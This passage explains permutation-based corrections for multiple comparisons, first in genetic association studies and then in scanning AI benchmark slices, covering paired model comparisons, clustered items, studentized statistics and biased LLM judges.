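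Of the 100 most skewed traits, 96 had a significant marker under Bonferroni's correction, but only 53 did under the permutation threshold. Among the most nearly normal traits, the number rose from 6 to 15. Nobody knows which of these associations are real, but there is no obvious reason for skewed traits to be more genetic than others, and John and colleagues consider the permutation results more realistic. In their simulations, where they knew which associations were real, the share of false findings under Bonferroni's correction rose from 30% to 50% as the traits became more skewed. The permutation threshold limited this increase, though for normal traits it let through slightly more false findings than Bonferroni's correction.

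When the p-values are sound, a permutation threshold can be only slightly less strict than Bonferroni's, even with hundreds of thousands of correlated markers. *Accounting for multiple comparisons in a genome-wide association study (GWAS)* analyzes a study in which permutation gave a threshold of 0.76 × 10⁻⁷ and Bonferroni's correction gave 0.71 × 10⁻⁷. Three quicker methods, which count each block of correlated markers as one test, gave thresholds between 2.7 and 3.7 × 10⁻⁷, which would have allowed an FWER of 15% to 20%. Estimating the effective number of tests from the correlations is therefore riskier than using permutation.

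The amount of computation required used to be the main objection to shuffling on this scale. With 1,000 plants, a million markers and 500 shuffles, permGWAS takes less than 1.8 hours on one graphics processor. John and colleagues estimate that one standard program would need at least 2.7 days and another at least 11. Their analysis of all 516 traits took less than eight days.

The published formula for the adjusted p-value is slightly wrong because it doesn't count the real data as one of the arrangements. With 100 shuffles, the real scan can then rank sixth among 101 and still pass at the 5% level, which makes the FWER 5.9%.

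### Subgroups that overlap by construction

Combinations of variants overlap as benchmark slices do, by sharing members, whereas individual markers are only correlated. The combination "variant A and variant B" defines the subgroup of people who carry both, and everyone who carries A, B and C also belongs to it. Thirty variants can form more than a billion combinations. Significant pattern mining, a branch of computer science, looks for combinations that are more common in one class of individuals than in another, such as patients and healthy people.

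Bonferroni's correction would make a billion tests nearly useless. The statistician Robert Tarone found a way to soften it, based on the fact that many of the tests can never raise a false alarm. Take a study of 50 people, ten of them patients. A subgroup looks most suspicious if all its members are patients, and this sets a limit on how small its p-value can be:

| Carriers of the combination | Smallest possible p-value |
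|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 3.7% |
| 3 | 0.61% |
| 4 | 0.091% |
| 5 | 0.012% |

The five runtimes in Sandbox Bench had a limit of this kind too. At a threshold of 0.1%, a subgroup of three carriers has no chance of a false alarm, so the correction doesn't need to allow for it. A subgroup is testable at a threshold if its smallest possible p-value is no larger than the threshold. Tarone's criterion chooses the largest threshold for which

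threshold × number of subgroups testable at that threshold ≤ α.

Suppose the study has 1,000 combinations, of which 950 have at most three carriers and 50 have between four and ten. Bonferroni's threshold is 0.005%, which a combination with five carriers cannot reach even if all five are patients. At 0.1%, only the 50 larger combinations are testable, and 50 × 0.1% is 5%. Tarone's threshold is therefore 0.1%, twenty times looser than Bonferroni's, and a combination with four carriers can reach it if all four are patients. The criterion can safely use the data to discard tests because the smallest possible p-value depends only on the numbers of carriers and patients, which shuffling does not change.

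Tarone's criterion still adds up the error rates of the remaining subgroups as if their false alarms never coincided. Shuffling the patient labels accounts for the overlap, but a naive implementation searches all combinations again for each of perhaps 10,000 shuffles. *Fast and Memory-Efficient Significant Pattern Mining via Permutation Testing* (Llinares López, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2015) presents an algorithm called Westfall-Young light that goes through the combinations only once. It uses minP, the version of the correction based on the smallest p-value.

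1. Draw all the shuffles of the patient labels in advance, and start with a lenient threshold.
2. Take the next combination. If it has too few carriers to be testable at the current threshold, skip it together with every longer combination that contains it. Adding a variant can only reduce the number of carriers.
3. Otherwise, compute its p-value in all the shuffles at once, and update the smallest p-value found so far in each shuffle.
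4. If more than 5% of the shuffles now have a p-value at or below the threshold, tighten the threshold until at most 5% do.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no combinations are left.

The algorithm never has to loosen the threshold after tightening it, because testing another combination can lower a shuffle's smallest p-value but cannot raise it. Any combination it skips as untestable stays untestable, so the final threshold is exactly the one that a full search with the same shuffles would have produced. Llinares López and colleagues compared the algorithm with its predecessor on 20 problems involving sets of items. The new algorithm was about a thousand times faster on six, and on another six the predecessor ran out of memory and crashed. In a search for substructures that distinguish classes of enzymes, the new algorithm finished in 3.6 hours, while the predecessor was still running after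 two weeks.

*Network-guided search for genetic heterogeneity between gene pairs* (Gumpinger, Rieck and colleagues, 2020) shows how much the overlap matters in practice. Gumpinger and colleagues searched for pairs of gene segments that jointly affect a yes-or-no trait in thale cress. A segment is a run of consecutive variants within a gene, and a plant counts as a carrier if it has any of the variants in either segment. They studied 20 traits, with only 84 to 177 plants for each. To limit the search, they considered only genes connected in a published network of 11,373 interactions. With shuffling, they found nine associations that none of the competing methods had detected, only two of which Tarone's criterion alone also found. For one pair of genes and a trait related to disease resistance, ten segment pairs were significant with shuffling, but none were with Tarone's criterion alone.

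Enlarging the family also made associations harder to detect. When Gumpinger and colleagues allowed only segments of a single variant, they found two associations that the wider search had missed. The wider search had tested the same pairs of variants, but correcting for so many other pairs made its threshold too strict to detect these two.

### Windows that the data choose

Few people carry any particular rare variant, so a test of one variant has little power. Researchers often pool all the rare variants in a stretch of the genome, called a window, and compare the people who carry at least one of them with everyone else. They seldom know where the relevant stretch begins and ends, so a window fixed in advance may miss part of it or dilute its signal with irrelevant variants. Researchers can instead use the data to choose the window, but the significance threshold then has to account for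 every window they could have chosen.

Suppose eight rare variants lie in a row, each carried by a different person. Half of the participants in this large study are patients, so if the variants have no effect, each carrier is equally likely to be a patient or healthy. A window's score is the number of patients among its carriers minus the number of healthy people. In the real data, the first six carriers are patients and the last two are healthy, so the highest-scoring window covers the first six variants and has a score of six.

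If the researchers had chosen this window in advance, its p-value would be 1/64, or 1.6%. But eight variants in a row have 36 possible windows, and Bonferroni's correction would raise the p-value to 56%. The max-statistic correction uses the probability that at least one window scores six or more by chance. This happens in 12 of the 256 equally likely arrangements of patients and healthy carriers, so the corrected p-value is 4.7%. It is much lower than Bonferroni's because the windows overlap, and because 30 of the 36 contain fewer than six variants and can't reach a score of six. The researchers' choice of window doesn't affect the calculation, because each arrangement is given the score of its highest-scoring window, wherever that window lies.

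*The exhaustive genomic scan approach, with an application to rare-variant association analysis* (Kanoungi, Nothnagel and colleagues, 2020) applies the correction to the whole genome. Its program, GECS, covers every possible window of consecutive variants and shuffles the patient and non-patient labels. A chromosome with 100,000 variants has about five billion windows, but many neighboring windows have the same carriers. Skipping these duplicates reduces the number of tests by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

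Researchers must also decide how rare a variant has to be for inclusion. Kanoungi and colleagues tried frequency limits of 1%, 3% and 5%, and calculated what this additional freedom costs. The thresholds below are p-values in billionths, each for an FWER of 5%:

| What the scan searches | 1,000 people | 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Single variants | 29.5 | 12.7 |
| All windows, 5% frequency limit | 1.60 | 0.69 |
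| All windows, best of three limits | 0.74 | 0.28 |

With 1,000 people, searching all windows instead of single variants makes the threshold 18 times stricter, and choosing the best of three frequency limits makes it about twice as strict again. Whether the wider search justifies the stricter threshold depends on the size of the effect. In simulations, the window search had at least comparable power when variants raised the odds of disease less than threefold, but no general advantage when both the effects and the sample were large. On real data for age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease, it found a window of six variants in an immune gene with a p-value of 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, well below that study's threshold of 1.43 × 10⁻⁹.

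Li and colleagues describe a similar scan, SCANG, in *Dynamic Scan Procedure for Detecting Rare-Variant Association Regions in Whole-Genome Sequencing Studies* (2019). It also uses the data to set the size and location of each window while controlling the genome-wide error rate. The software's documentation, *Dynamic Window SCANG*, defines the threshold as the 1 − α quantile of a Monte Carlo sample, so it comes from scans simulated under the null hypothesis rather than from shuffled trait values. The principle is the same because the best window is chosen separately in each simulated scan.

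### When individuals are not interchangeable

GECS cannot adjust for age, sex or ancestry. It shuffles patient status among all participants, which assumes that everyone is interchangeable if the variants have no effect. Kanoungi and colleagues therefore retested their best windows with a method that can adjust for these factors. The second test helps rule out a misleading association, but it is not an independent replication because it uses the same people.

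Ancestry is the best-known reason that shuffling can produce false positives in genetics. Suppose a study combines two populations of equal size. In one, 80% of people carry a harmless variant and 80% have the disease. In the other, both figures are 20%. Within each population, carriers are no more likely to be ill than anyone else, but in the combined study 68% of carriers are ill and only 32% of non-carriers are. Shuffling across the whole study brings both rates to about 50%, so the real gap looks too large to be chance and the test wrongly flags the variant. A larger sample makes this worse, because the real gap stays the same while the shuffled gaps shrink.

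Gumpinger and colleagues encountered this problem in a study of migraine. They pooled 5,013 Dutch, German and Finnish patients and compared those whose migraines begin with visual disturbances, known as aura, with the rest. All the Finnish patients had migraine with aura, so any variant more common in Finland would appear to be linked to aura. Geneticists measure such distortion with an inflation factor, which compares the typical test statistic with the value expected by chance and should be close to 1. It was 4.85 in the pooled data, but only about 1.2 among the Dutch or the German patients alone. Grouping the patients by genetic similarity and comparing them within groups reduced the inflation factor.

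The most direct remedy is to shuffle only within groups. In the two-population example, shuffling within each population keeps the gap between 68% and 32% on average, so the real gap is no longer surprising. In 1994, Churchill and Doerge had already suggested shuffling within classes when plants differ in a gene known to have a large effect. They warned that the error rate is no longer guaranteed if researchers use the same data to define the classes. Using too many classes can also reduce power.

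Classes don't work well for a covariate (a background variable) that varies continuously, such as age. Halle and Langaas (2016), in *Permutation in genetic association studies with covariates*, compare the alternatives. One is to predict each person's trait from the covariates alone, subtract the prediction, and shuffle the remainders, called residuals. Halle and Langaas simulated 5,000 datasets with 400 people, 100 correlated markers that had no effect, and one covariate that did. With a target of 5%, the FWER was:

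| Strength of the covariate's effect | Shuffling trait values | Shuffling residuals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 5.2% |
| 1.0 | 0.02% | 5.2% |

Here, ignoring the covariate led to too few false alarms instead of too many. The covariate was unrelated to the markers, so it could not create spurious associations. But the real test statistics had the covariate's influence removed, while the shuffled trait values still contained it as extra noise. This inflated the shuffled maxima and made the threshold too strict. With an even stronger effect of 1.5, shuffling trait values required a p-value below one in a billion, when 0.08% would have been enough, so the scan would miss nearly everything.

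Residuals are only approximately exchangeable, and the approximation is worse for yes-or-no outcomes. If one person has a 50% chance of disease given their covariates and another has a 2% chance, the first person's residual varies much more. Halle and Langaas therefore divide each residual by its estimated standard deviation before shuffling. In their simulations with yes-or-no outcomes and a strong covariate, this gave an FWER of 3.2%, compared with 0.6% for shuffling the outcomes themselves. Simulating new outcomes from the fitted model came closest to the target, at 4.7%.

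Halle and Langaas point out that shuffling the genotypes among people, while leaving the traits and covariates in place, breaks the link between genotypes and covariates. This shuffle therefore fails when the covariate is ancestry, which is itself a property of the genotypes.

Family relationships raise the same problem, but individuals can't be sorted neatly into classes because every pair may be related to a different degree. In *Genome-Wide Association Mapping of Quantitative Traits in Outbred Mice*, the researchers simulated a trait that was more similar in closer relatives, then gave the mouse with the highest simulated value the highest real value, the next mouse the next highest, and so on. This permutes the real values while keeping relatives similar to each other. They repeated this 100 times and recorded the strongest association in each scan. Another approach is to transform the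 trait values so that relatives are no longer correlated, and then shuffle them. According to *Fast and powerful genome wide association of dense genetic data*, this can be slow because the correlations have to be estimated again for each trait and each shuffle.

### Why the method suits genetics

The correction works in genetics partly because genotypes are fixed before anyone measures the trait. A researcher can choose which variants to group together, but cannot change who carries them. In an experimental cross, chance also decides which parent's version of a gene each descendant inherits, which makes the individuals nearly exchangeable. *Integrative QTL analysis of gene expression and chromatin accessibility identifies multi-tissue patterns* relies on this for a set of mouse strains bred to be equally related. Later simulations based on the strains' actual genomes still showed slight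 departures from exchangeability for traits influenced by many genes.

The family is also enumerable. It may contain billions of combinations or windows, but a written rule determines which ones belong to it, and a program can test each one or prove that it cannot affect the result. Researchers who narrow the family need a reason that doesn't come from the results. *Higher-order genetic interaction discovery with network-based biological priors* (Pellizzoni, Muzio and Borgwardt, 2023) extends the search from pairs of genes to larger groups, and recommends choosing the groups from existing biological knowledge or with a separate validation dataset.

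Finally, geneticists can usually find a shuffle that matches their null hypothesis, although an obvious choice may be wrong. The paper on *GLOSSI*, a method for testing whether a set of genes is associated with a disease, simulates two ways to shuffle. Reassigning the disease among people gave false positives in 5.1% to 5.3% of tests, close to the 5% target. Genes of different sizes are not interchangeable, even if the people are, so reassigning genes to the set gave false positives in 27% of tests when the genes outside the set were half the size of those inside, and in 0.4% when they were twice the size.

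## Choosing the comparison and what to shuffle in an AI evaluation

An evaluator can compare a slice with the rest of the benchmark, with an older model, with the same model under other conditions, or with a fixed threshold. Each comparison has its own null hypothesis and needs its own shuffle. The same slice can be significant in one comparison and not in another.

| Comparison | Null hypothesis for a slice | What to shuffle | What a rejection shows |
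|---|---|---|---|
| One model, slice against the rest | Belonging to the slice has nothing to do with passing | Passes and fails, across items | The model passes these items more often than others |
| New model against a reference model | The two models are interchangeable on every item in the slice | The two models' results, within each item | The new model does better on at least some of these items |
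| One model with and without tools | The tools make no difference on any item in the slice | The two conditions' results, within each item | The tools help on at least some of these items |
| Slice against a danger threshold | The success rate is at most the threshold | Nothing | The success rate is above the threshold |

### One model, slice against the rest

The test of Astra's runtimes was a comparison of this kind. To extend it to a whole scan, the evaluator shuffles the passes and fails across all items and leaves every item's slice labels in place. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, ran such a scan on a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to find renewal codes in documents full of linked tables. The model failed 65% of the questions that needed a chain of three lookups and 7.5% of those that needed one. The difference is real, but it comes from the questions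 as much as from the model, since a longer chain gives any model more chances to go wrong. Likewise, a slice with a high pass rate may simply contain easy questions.

An evaluator can allow for item difficulty by shuffling within strata, here groups of similarly difficult items, just as geneticists shuffle within populations to allow for ancestry. Suppose a model passes 36 of a benchmark's 40 easy items and 18 of its 60 hard ones. A slice on one topic contains 20 of the easy items and 10 of the hard ones, and the model passes 18 and 3 of them. These match its overall rates for easy and hard items, but its pass rate is 70% inside the slice and 47% outside it because the slice has a larger share of easy items. Shuffling across the whole benchmark gives the slice's higher pass rate a p-value of about 3%. If the evaluator instead shuffles easy items only with easy items and hard items only with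 hard ones, the slice averages 21 passes in the shuffled data, the same number as in the real data.

The evaluator has to define the strata using something other than the results under test, such as earlier models' pass rates or the time human experts need. If the evaluator sorted items by whether the new model passed them, each stratum would contain only passes or only fails, and shuffling would change nothing. A slice that fills a whole stratum is untestable for the same reason.

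With results from many models, an evaluator can estimate model strength and item easiness together. The Rasch model, from educational testing, gives each language model m a strength θₘ and each item i an easiness βᵢ, and sets the log-odds of a pass to θₘ + βᵢ. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) adds a term that depends on the distance between a model and an item in an abstract space. With this term, a group of items can favor one model over another of similar overall strength, which is the pattern a scan for unexpected capabilities is meant to find.

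### A new model against a reference model

Comparing two models on the same items solves most of the difficulty problem, because each item serves as its own control. The null hypothesis, which we call the no-change null, is that each item's distribution of results is the same for both models. This is stricter than requiring an unchanged average, since gains on some items can cancel losses on others. If the null holds, the evaluator can swap the two models' results on any item, as in the earlier eight-question example.

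Pairing also makes the comparison more precise. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six small models on 1,497 shared questions. The standard error of a difference between two models was about 0.013 with pairing and 0.016 without it, so an unpaired comparison would need roughly 50% more questions to be as precise. With more than two models, the test shuffles results among all the models instead of swapping them between two. To test whether any of its 13 models differ, *PerfArena* (2026), which ranks models by the performance of the code they write, shuffles the model labels among solutions to the same problem in the same programming language.

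On Sandbox Bench, the paired comparison picks out a different slice from the unpaired one. GPT-5.6 Sol solved only one target, a runtime. If Astra solved that target too, the results are:

| Targets | Astra only | Both models | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtimes | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| File parsers | 5 | 0 | 9 |
| Egress proxies | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Astra has nine wins and no losses. Runtimes have the highest success rate, but parsers provide the strongest evidence of a change. Three wins out of three on runtimes have a p-value of 1/8, or 12.5%, while five out of five on parsers have a p-value of 1/32, or 3.1%. MaxT leaves the parser p-value unchanged because the other two slices have too few disagreements to match the parsers' score of 2.24 (net wins divided by the square root of the number of disagreements) in any shuffle.

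### Gains above the overall gain

If the new model is better at nearly everything, the scan will reject the no-change null in most slices and reveal little about where the model is unusual. *ATHOS* (Wang, 2026) reanalyzed an HIV trial that shows the same pattern. One drug combination raised patients' counts of CD4 immune cells by an average of 72 per cubic millimeter more than the comparison drug, about nine times the standard error. A step-down scan confirmed a benefit in 188 of 221 overlapping subgroups. The other 33 subgroups all had estimated benefits of at least 30 cells but were small, with a median of 95 patients, so the scan had mostly sorted the subgroups by how much data they contained.

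Showing that an effect differs between subgroups also requires a direct test of the difference, because one subgroup can pass and another fail even when the effect is the same in both. For a weaker combination, Wang's scan confirmed a benefit for patients under 40 but not for older patients, whose adjusted p-value was 0.55. A direct test of the difference between the two age groups had a p-value of 0.17, so the trial did not establish that age mattered. Likewise, an evaluator who wants to claim that a model improved more at virology than at other subjects has to test that difference directly.

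To test whether a slice improved more than the rest, an evaluator can keep each item's two results together and shuffle the changes (win, loss or no change) across items. The statistic is the average change inside the slice minus the average change outside it. Astra gained three of the five runtimes and six of the other 17 targets. When the nine wins are shuffled at random across all 22 targets, runtimes get three or more in 32% of arrangements, so the larger gain on runtimes could easily be due to chance.

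This test can mislead because items differ in how much room they leave for improvement. A model cannot gain on items its predecessor already solved, and it gains little on items far too hard for both models. A uniformly better model will therefore show its largest gains on items of medium difficulty. Shuffling within difficulty strata reduces the problem.

Under the Rasch model, the evaluator can avoid it altogether by using only the items on which the two models disagree. If the models' results on an item are independent given their strengths, the odds that the new model won a disagreement are

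P(new passes, old fails) / P(new fails, old passes) = exp(θ_new + βᵢ) / exp(θ_old + βᵢ) = exp(θ_new − θ_old).

The easiness βᵢ cancels, so a uniformly better model should win about the same share of disagreements in every slice, however hard the slice is. The evaluator can therefore shuffle the wins and losses among the disagreements.

In the earlier example of two overlapping slices, the new model won questions 1 to 6 and lost questions 7 and 8. Slice A, which contains the six wins, had an adjusted p-value of 2.7% under swapping. The new test instead shuffles the two losses among the eight questions, which can be done in 28 ways. One of these puts both losses outside slice A, and another puts both outside slice B, so slice A's adjusted p-value is 2/28, or 7.1%. The new model is significantly better on slice A, but its advantage there is not significantly larger than its overall advantage.

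This test needs losses as well as wins. With Astra's nine wins and no losses, every shuffle gives the same result and the p-value is 100%. The test also assumes that every item responds equally to a model's overall strength. If the items in one slice separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, a stronger model will win a larger share of the disagreements there without having any special skill in that slice.

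Another approach measures each slice against anchor items, which the evaluator expects to be stable. This is useful if the capability being tested makes up much of the benchmark, because the overall gain then includes most of the signal. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) uses 63 anchors to test whether another 187 math questions change in difficulty when translated from English. Depending on the language, 34% to 63% of the 187 questions changed, even after the correction for the anchors. When shifts are this common, finding some is unsurprising, and the choice of anchors can affect which slices stand out.

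All of these tests use data from outside the slice, so real effects elsewhere can distort their results. Wang notes that an adjustment fitted to everyone's outcomes leaves only weak control of the FWER. Lift has the same weakness, and Repantis and colleagues do not claim strong control for their scan.

The plain gain on a slice is usually the better basis for a decision about safeguards, because a model that has become much better at writing exploits is no less dangerous if it has improved equally at everything else. The amount by which a slice's gain exceeds the overall gain is more useful for finding out why a model changed, for example whether its training concentrated on one subject.

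### One model with and without tools

Evaluators also compare a model with itself, with and without a web browser, a longer time limit or better instructions. Providing such help is part of elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability. The shuffle again swaps the two scores within each item, but a rejection now shows that the extra help matters on that slice, not that the model is more capable than its predecessor.

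*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) uses this design to compare kinds of feedback on code. Tasks with the same result in both conditions contribute zero to every shuffle, so ties are not a problem. *OPINE-World* (2026) compares a full game-playing system with a stripped-down version across 25 games. It first reduces each game to one difference in completed levels, because the levels and actions within a run are not independent.

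The benefit of elicitation can depend on the model. *HiBayES*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that more reasoning effort improved some models' results on GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step assistant tasks. A slice that shows no signal in the unaided condition may therefore show one after better elicitation.

The swap is valid only if the two conditions would be interchangeable when the tools are useless. An evaluator who gives the model four attempts with tools and one attempt without them violates this requirement. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, the chance of at least one success rises from 30% to 76% even if the tools do nothing. The two conditions need the same number of attempts and the same scoring rule.

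### A slice against a fixed threshold

A developer's rule may refer to an absolute level, such as solving half the tasks in a category. There is then no second set of results to swap, and shuffling passes among items would only compare the slices with each other. For a single slice, the evaluator can use the exact binomial test, which *Towards Automated Recommendation of Steady-State Detection Algorithms for Software Performance Benchmarks* (2026) uses to compare a success rate with random choice. If the model passes x of n items and the threshold is p₀, the p-value is the probability of at least x passes at a true rate of p₀:

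p = Σ (n choose j) p₀ʲ (1 − p₀)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from x to n.

Astra's four successes on five runtimes have a p-value of 6/32, or 19%, against a threshold of 50%.

For a whole scan, the evaluator can simulate the null hypothesis:

1. Generate a pass or a fail for every item in the benchmark, with a probability of p₀ for a pass.
2. Compute the binomial p-value of every slice from these simulated results and record the smallest.
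3. Repeat this many times, and find the cutoff that the smallest p-value reaches in at most 5% of simulations.

This is minP with simulated data instead of shuffled data, and it accounts for overlap in the same way.

The simulation assumes that items are independent. Differences in difficulty do little harm, since the number of passes varies less when some items are almost certain to pass and others almost certain to fail. Clusters of related items do more harm because they make the number vary more. The evaluator can simulate the clusters, but this requires an estimate of how strongly their items are related. AISI's framework estimates such variation with a statistical model of repeated runs within items, items within subdomains, and subdomains within domains. The reliability of the resulting threshold then depends on that model.

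Showing that a rate is slightly above a threshold takes many items. *KinyaMed* (2026), which sets requirements for a medical text dataset, calculates that it would take 710 independent items to show an accuracy above 82% if the true accuracy were 86%. For a 91% threshold, the requirement falls from 1,535 items at a true rate of 93% to 145 at 97%. These calculations allow a 20% chance of missing the effect and don't correct for testing multiple slices. A slice with a few dozen items will pass such a test only if its success rate is far above the threshold.

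### Items that must move together

As SRE-Bench showed, shuffling single items sets the threshold too low when related items tend to succeed or fail together. Several wordings of one question and repeated runs of one task also form clusters of related items. In August 2026, Mandujano Reyes published simulations of three settings, each with 250 clusters of related questions. The standard error of a model's mean score was on average 1.4, 1.6 and 2.1 times the estimate that ignored the clusters. Evan Miller had earlier found ratios of up to three on real reading and math benchmarks.

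Errors of this size matter even in a single test. If the statistic is roughly normal, a one-sided test at the 5% level that ignores the clusters would have false-alarm rates of about 12%, 15% and 22% in the three settings. The inflation is proportionally larger in a scan because the threshold is further out in the tail. A single slice should exceed three standard errors by chance 0.13% of the time. If the true standard error is 1.6 times the assumed one, this happens 3% of the time, more than twenty times as often.

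The effect can change a study's conclusions. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) measures a small model's progress over three rounds of training on 889 exam items built from only 25 templates. Some gains passed a test on individual items but failed one that accounted for the shared templates. In the third round, only one of four training lineages still had a 95% interval that excluded zero.

The remedy is to shuffle whole clusters. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for software agents, has 60 tasks that each condition attempts three times. Its test swaps all three runs of a task together. *FDE-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on configuring software environments, sorts its tasks into 14 families and flips the sign of each family as a block, which gives 2^14 = 16,384 sign patterns. In its comparison of Gemini 3.6 Flash with the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 24 of these patterns produce a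 difference at least as large as the observed one, so the p-value is 0.15%.

With 12 clusters, there are 4,096 sign patterns, few enough for *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, to go through them all. The smallest possible one-sided p-value is then 0.02%, but only for a test that uses all 12 clusters. A slice with four clusters has 16 patterns, so its p-value cannot fall below 6.25% and it can never be significant at the 5% level, even before any correction. A slice needs at least five clusters to reach that level in a one-sided test. A two-sided test needs six because reversing all the signs always gives an equally extreme result (*Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations*, 2026). When there are so few patterns, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats the permutation test as support for a minimum effect size set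 in advance, not as the finding itself.

If the models answer every item independently and the no-change null holds exactly, an evaluator can validly swap the two models' scores on single items, even within a cluster. But a rejection may then come from one program on which the new model does especially well. That would show that the models differ on those items, but it would be weak evidence about a whole topic such as firmware. If the evaluator swaps whole programs instead, a rejection requires the gain to recur across programs, which is better evidence of a general capability.

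When the evaluator compares a slice with the rest, the correct shuffle depends on whether the attribute that defines the slice varies within a cluster. In SRE-Bench, all of a program's items share the same language, so the evaluator should shuffle the language labels among the 19 programs. The compiled form varies within a program, so a test of one form should shuffle results only among the forms of the same program. MaxT needs a common shuffle for all its slices, but the evaluator can scan the language slices and the compiled-form slices separately at 2.5% each. A slice that consists of a single program can't have a p-value below 1/19, or 5.3%, so the scan couldn't flag any of the 19 program slices.

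### Choosing the statistic

Like net wins, raw lift is a poor scale for slices of different sizes. At a true pass rate of 50%, the standard deviation of the observed pass rate is about 16 percentage points for a 10-item slice but only 3.5 for a 200-item slice. The small slices therefore produce most of the shuffled maxima. If they push the threshold to 40 points, a 200-item slice in a much larger benchmark will fall short of it with a lift of 20 points, even though that lift is more than five standard deviations.

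A studentized statistic divides the lift by its estimated standard error:

T = (mean inside − mean outside) / √(s²_in / n_in + s²_out / n_out),

where n is the number of items and s² the sample variance of their scores. The evaluator recalculates the standard error in every shuffle.

Studentizing also helps when two groups have the same average but different variances. In simulations for *Randomization Inference* (2024), permutation tests based on the raw difference in means rejected too often, while studentized tests rejected at about the right rate. *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests* (2013) explains that when the averages are equal, the shuffled and real studentized statistics have the same distribution in large samples. According to *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (2020), studentizing also limits the chance of naming the wrong group as better to half the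 significance level. Handling unequal variances matters for partial-credit scores and averages over repeated runs. Single pass/fail results have equal variances when their pass rates are equal, so for them the main benefit of studentizing is the common scale.

Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, built a studentized permutation test into a toolbox for medical image classifiers. The user sets the minimum group size and how many properties a group may combine, and the program tests every eligible group and applies Holm's correction. It compares each group with people who differ on every property that defines the group. For example, it compares women under 25 with men aged 25 or over, leaving out young men and older women. Applied to SRE-Bench, this method would compare firmware written in Rust with programs that are neither firmware nor written in Rust. That contrast is sharper than the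 usual one, but the evaluator couldn't tell whether the language or the kind of software was responsible for a difference. Replacing Holm's correction with maxT would require computing every contrast from the same shuffle of all the items.

The choice of performance measure also matters. Sutariya and Petersen found that a skin-cancer classifier's accuracy differed significantly between subgroups, apparently because malignant lesions were more common in some than in others. They found no significant differences when they measured how well the classifier ranked malignant lesions above benign ones, which does not depend on how common malignant lesions are. Similarly, a model that guesses on a multiple-choice benchmark gets about half of two-option questions right but only about a fifth of five-option questions, so an evaluator should put the two types in separate strata.

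Very small slices can make a studentized scan useless. Suppose a model passes all five items in a slice and half of the 500 items outside it. The sample variance inside the slice is zero, so the estimated standard error comes only from the other items, and T is about 22, even though a model with a 50% pass rate has a 1-in-32 chance of passing all five. Shuffling also produces slices like this, and if the benchmark has several very small slices, the threshold rises so high that large slices can't exceed it. Wang excludes groups with fewer than five members in either arm of a trial and, for yes-or-no outcomes, sets a minimum of 1/(4(n + 1)) for each variance. This minimum reduces T in the example to about 5. For pass/fail items, the evaluator can instead calculate the standard error from the pass rate of the whole benchmark, which shuffling doesn't change. This reduces T to 2.2.

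A slice also has to leave enough questions outside it for comparison. Repantis and colleagues dropped a property that 141 of 150 questions shared because it left only nine. As with Tarone's criterion, the evaluator can safely exclude slices by size or, in a paired comparison, by number of disagreements, because shuffling changes neither.

Rounding in a computer can make tied statistics look slightly different, so for pass/fail results Wang calculates them from whole-number counts.

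### Graders that favor some slices

Shuffling treats the recorded grades as correct. If a grader is too generous on one topic, the grades on that topic are higher, and a permutation test will detect the difference. More data makes this worse, because chance variation shrinks while the grader's bias stays the same.

The risk is greatest when an LLM judge, a language model that grades other outputs, replaces human experts. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) demonstrates this with 860 student essays on four topics. Six LLM judges scored the essays, and their average agreed reasonably well with trained human raters (kappa = 0.66, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). A standard test found a difference between the topics in the judges' scores (p = 0.00019) but not in the human scores (p = 0.47). The judges had mainly overrated essays about being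 busy, by 0.15 points on a five-point scale, and underrated essays about distance learning, by 0.06 points. Shuffling the topic labels would not have removed this pattern, because it was in the scores themselves.

Higher agreement is not enough to prevent such errors. In Arawjo's simulations with pass/fail grades, a judge with a kappa of 0.81 produced false positives in about 37% of tests, against a target of 5%. For scores on a five-point scale, the risk of false positives was greatest at agreement levels of 0.80 to 0.90. This is probably because a consistent judge adds little random noise, so even a small bias becomes statistically significant.

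The bias can also vary within one benchmark. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) examines a judge that preferred longer answers on deliberately misleading subsets of a test but not on a subset of ordinary questions. On one misleading subset, correcting for length and format raised the judge's agreement with the reference labels from 0.58 to 0.86. The judge alone would have caused differences between slices defined by question format.

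Swapping two models' results within an item removes a grader's bias only if the bias affects both models equally. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, tested whether judges treated 35 coding agents equally, using fixes for 250 software issues that had already passed or failed automated tests. Li shuffled each judge's verdicts among agents that had attempted the same issue and had the same test result. All three judges' verdicts depended on which agent had written the fix (p = 0.0001 for each). The judges accepted failed fixes from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than failed fixes from the weaker half. When Claude Opus 4.5 replaced Claude Opus 4, the improvement was 10 to 16 points according to the judges' verdicts but only four points according to the automated tests, which was not clearly different from zero.

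The comparison with and without tools can have the same problem if tools make answers longer or more polished. Bias can also hide a real effect. In Arawjo's example with artificial data, scores from a judge that rewarded length showed no improvement from a prompt for plainer writing, although the true improvement was 1.5 points out of 25. When a slice is compared with a fixed threshold, there is no second result to cancel any of the bias, so a generous grader can be enough to raise the slice's score above the threshold.

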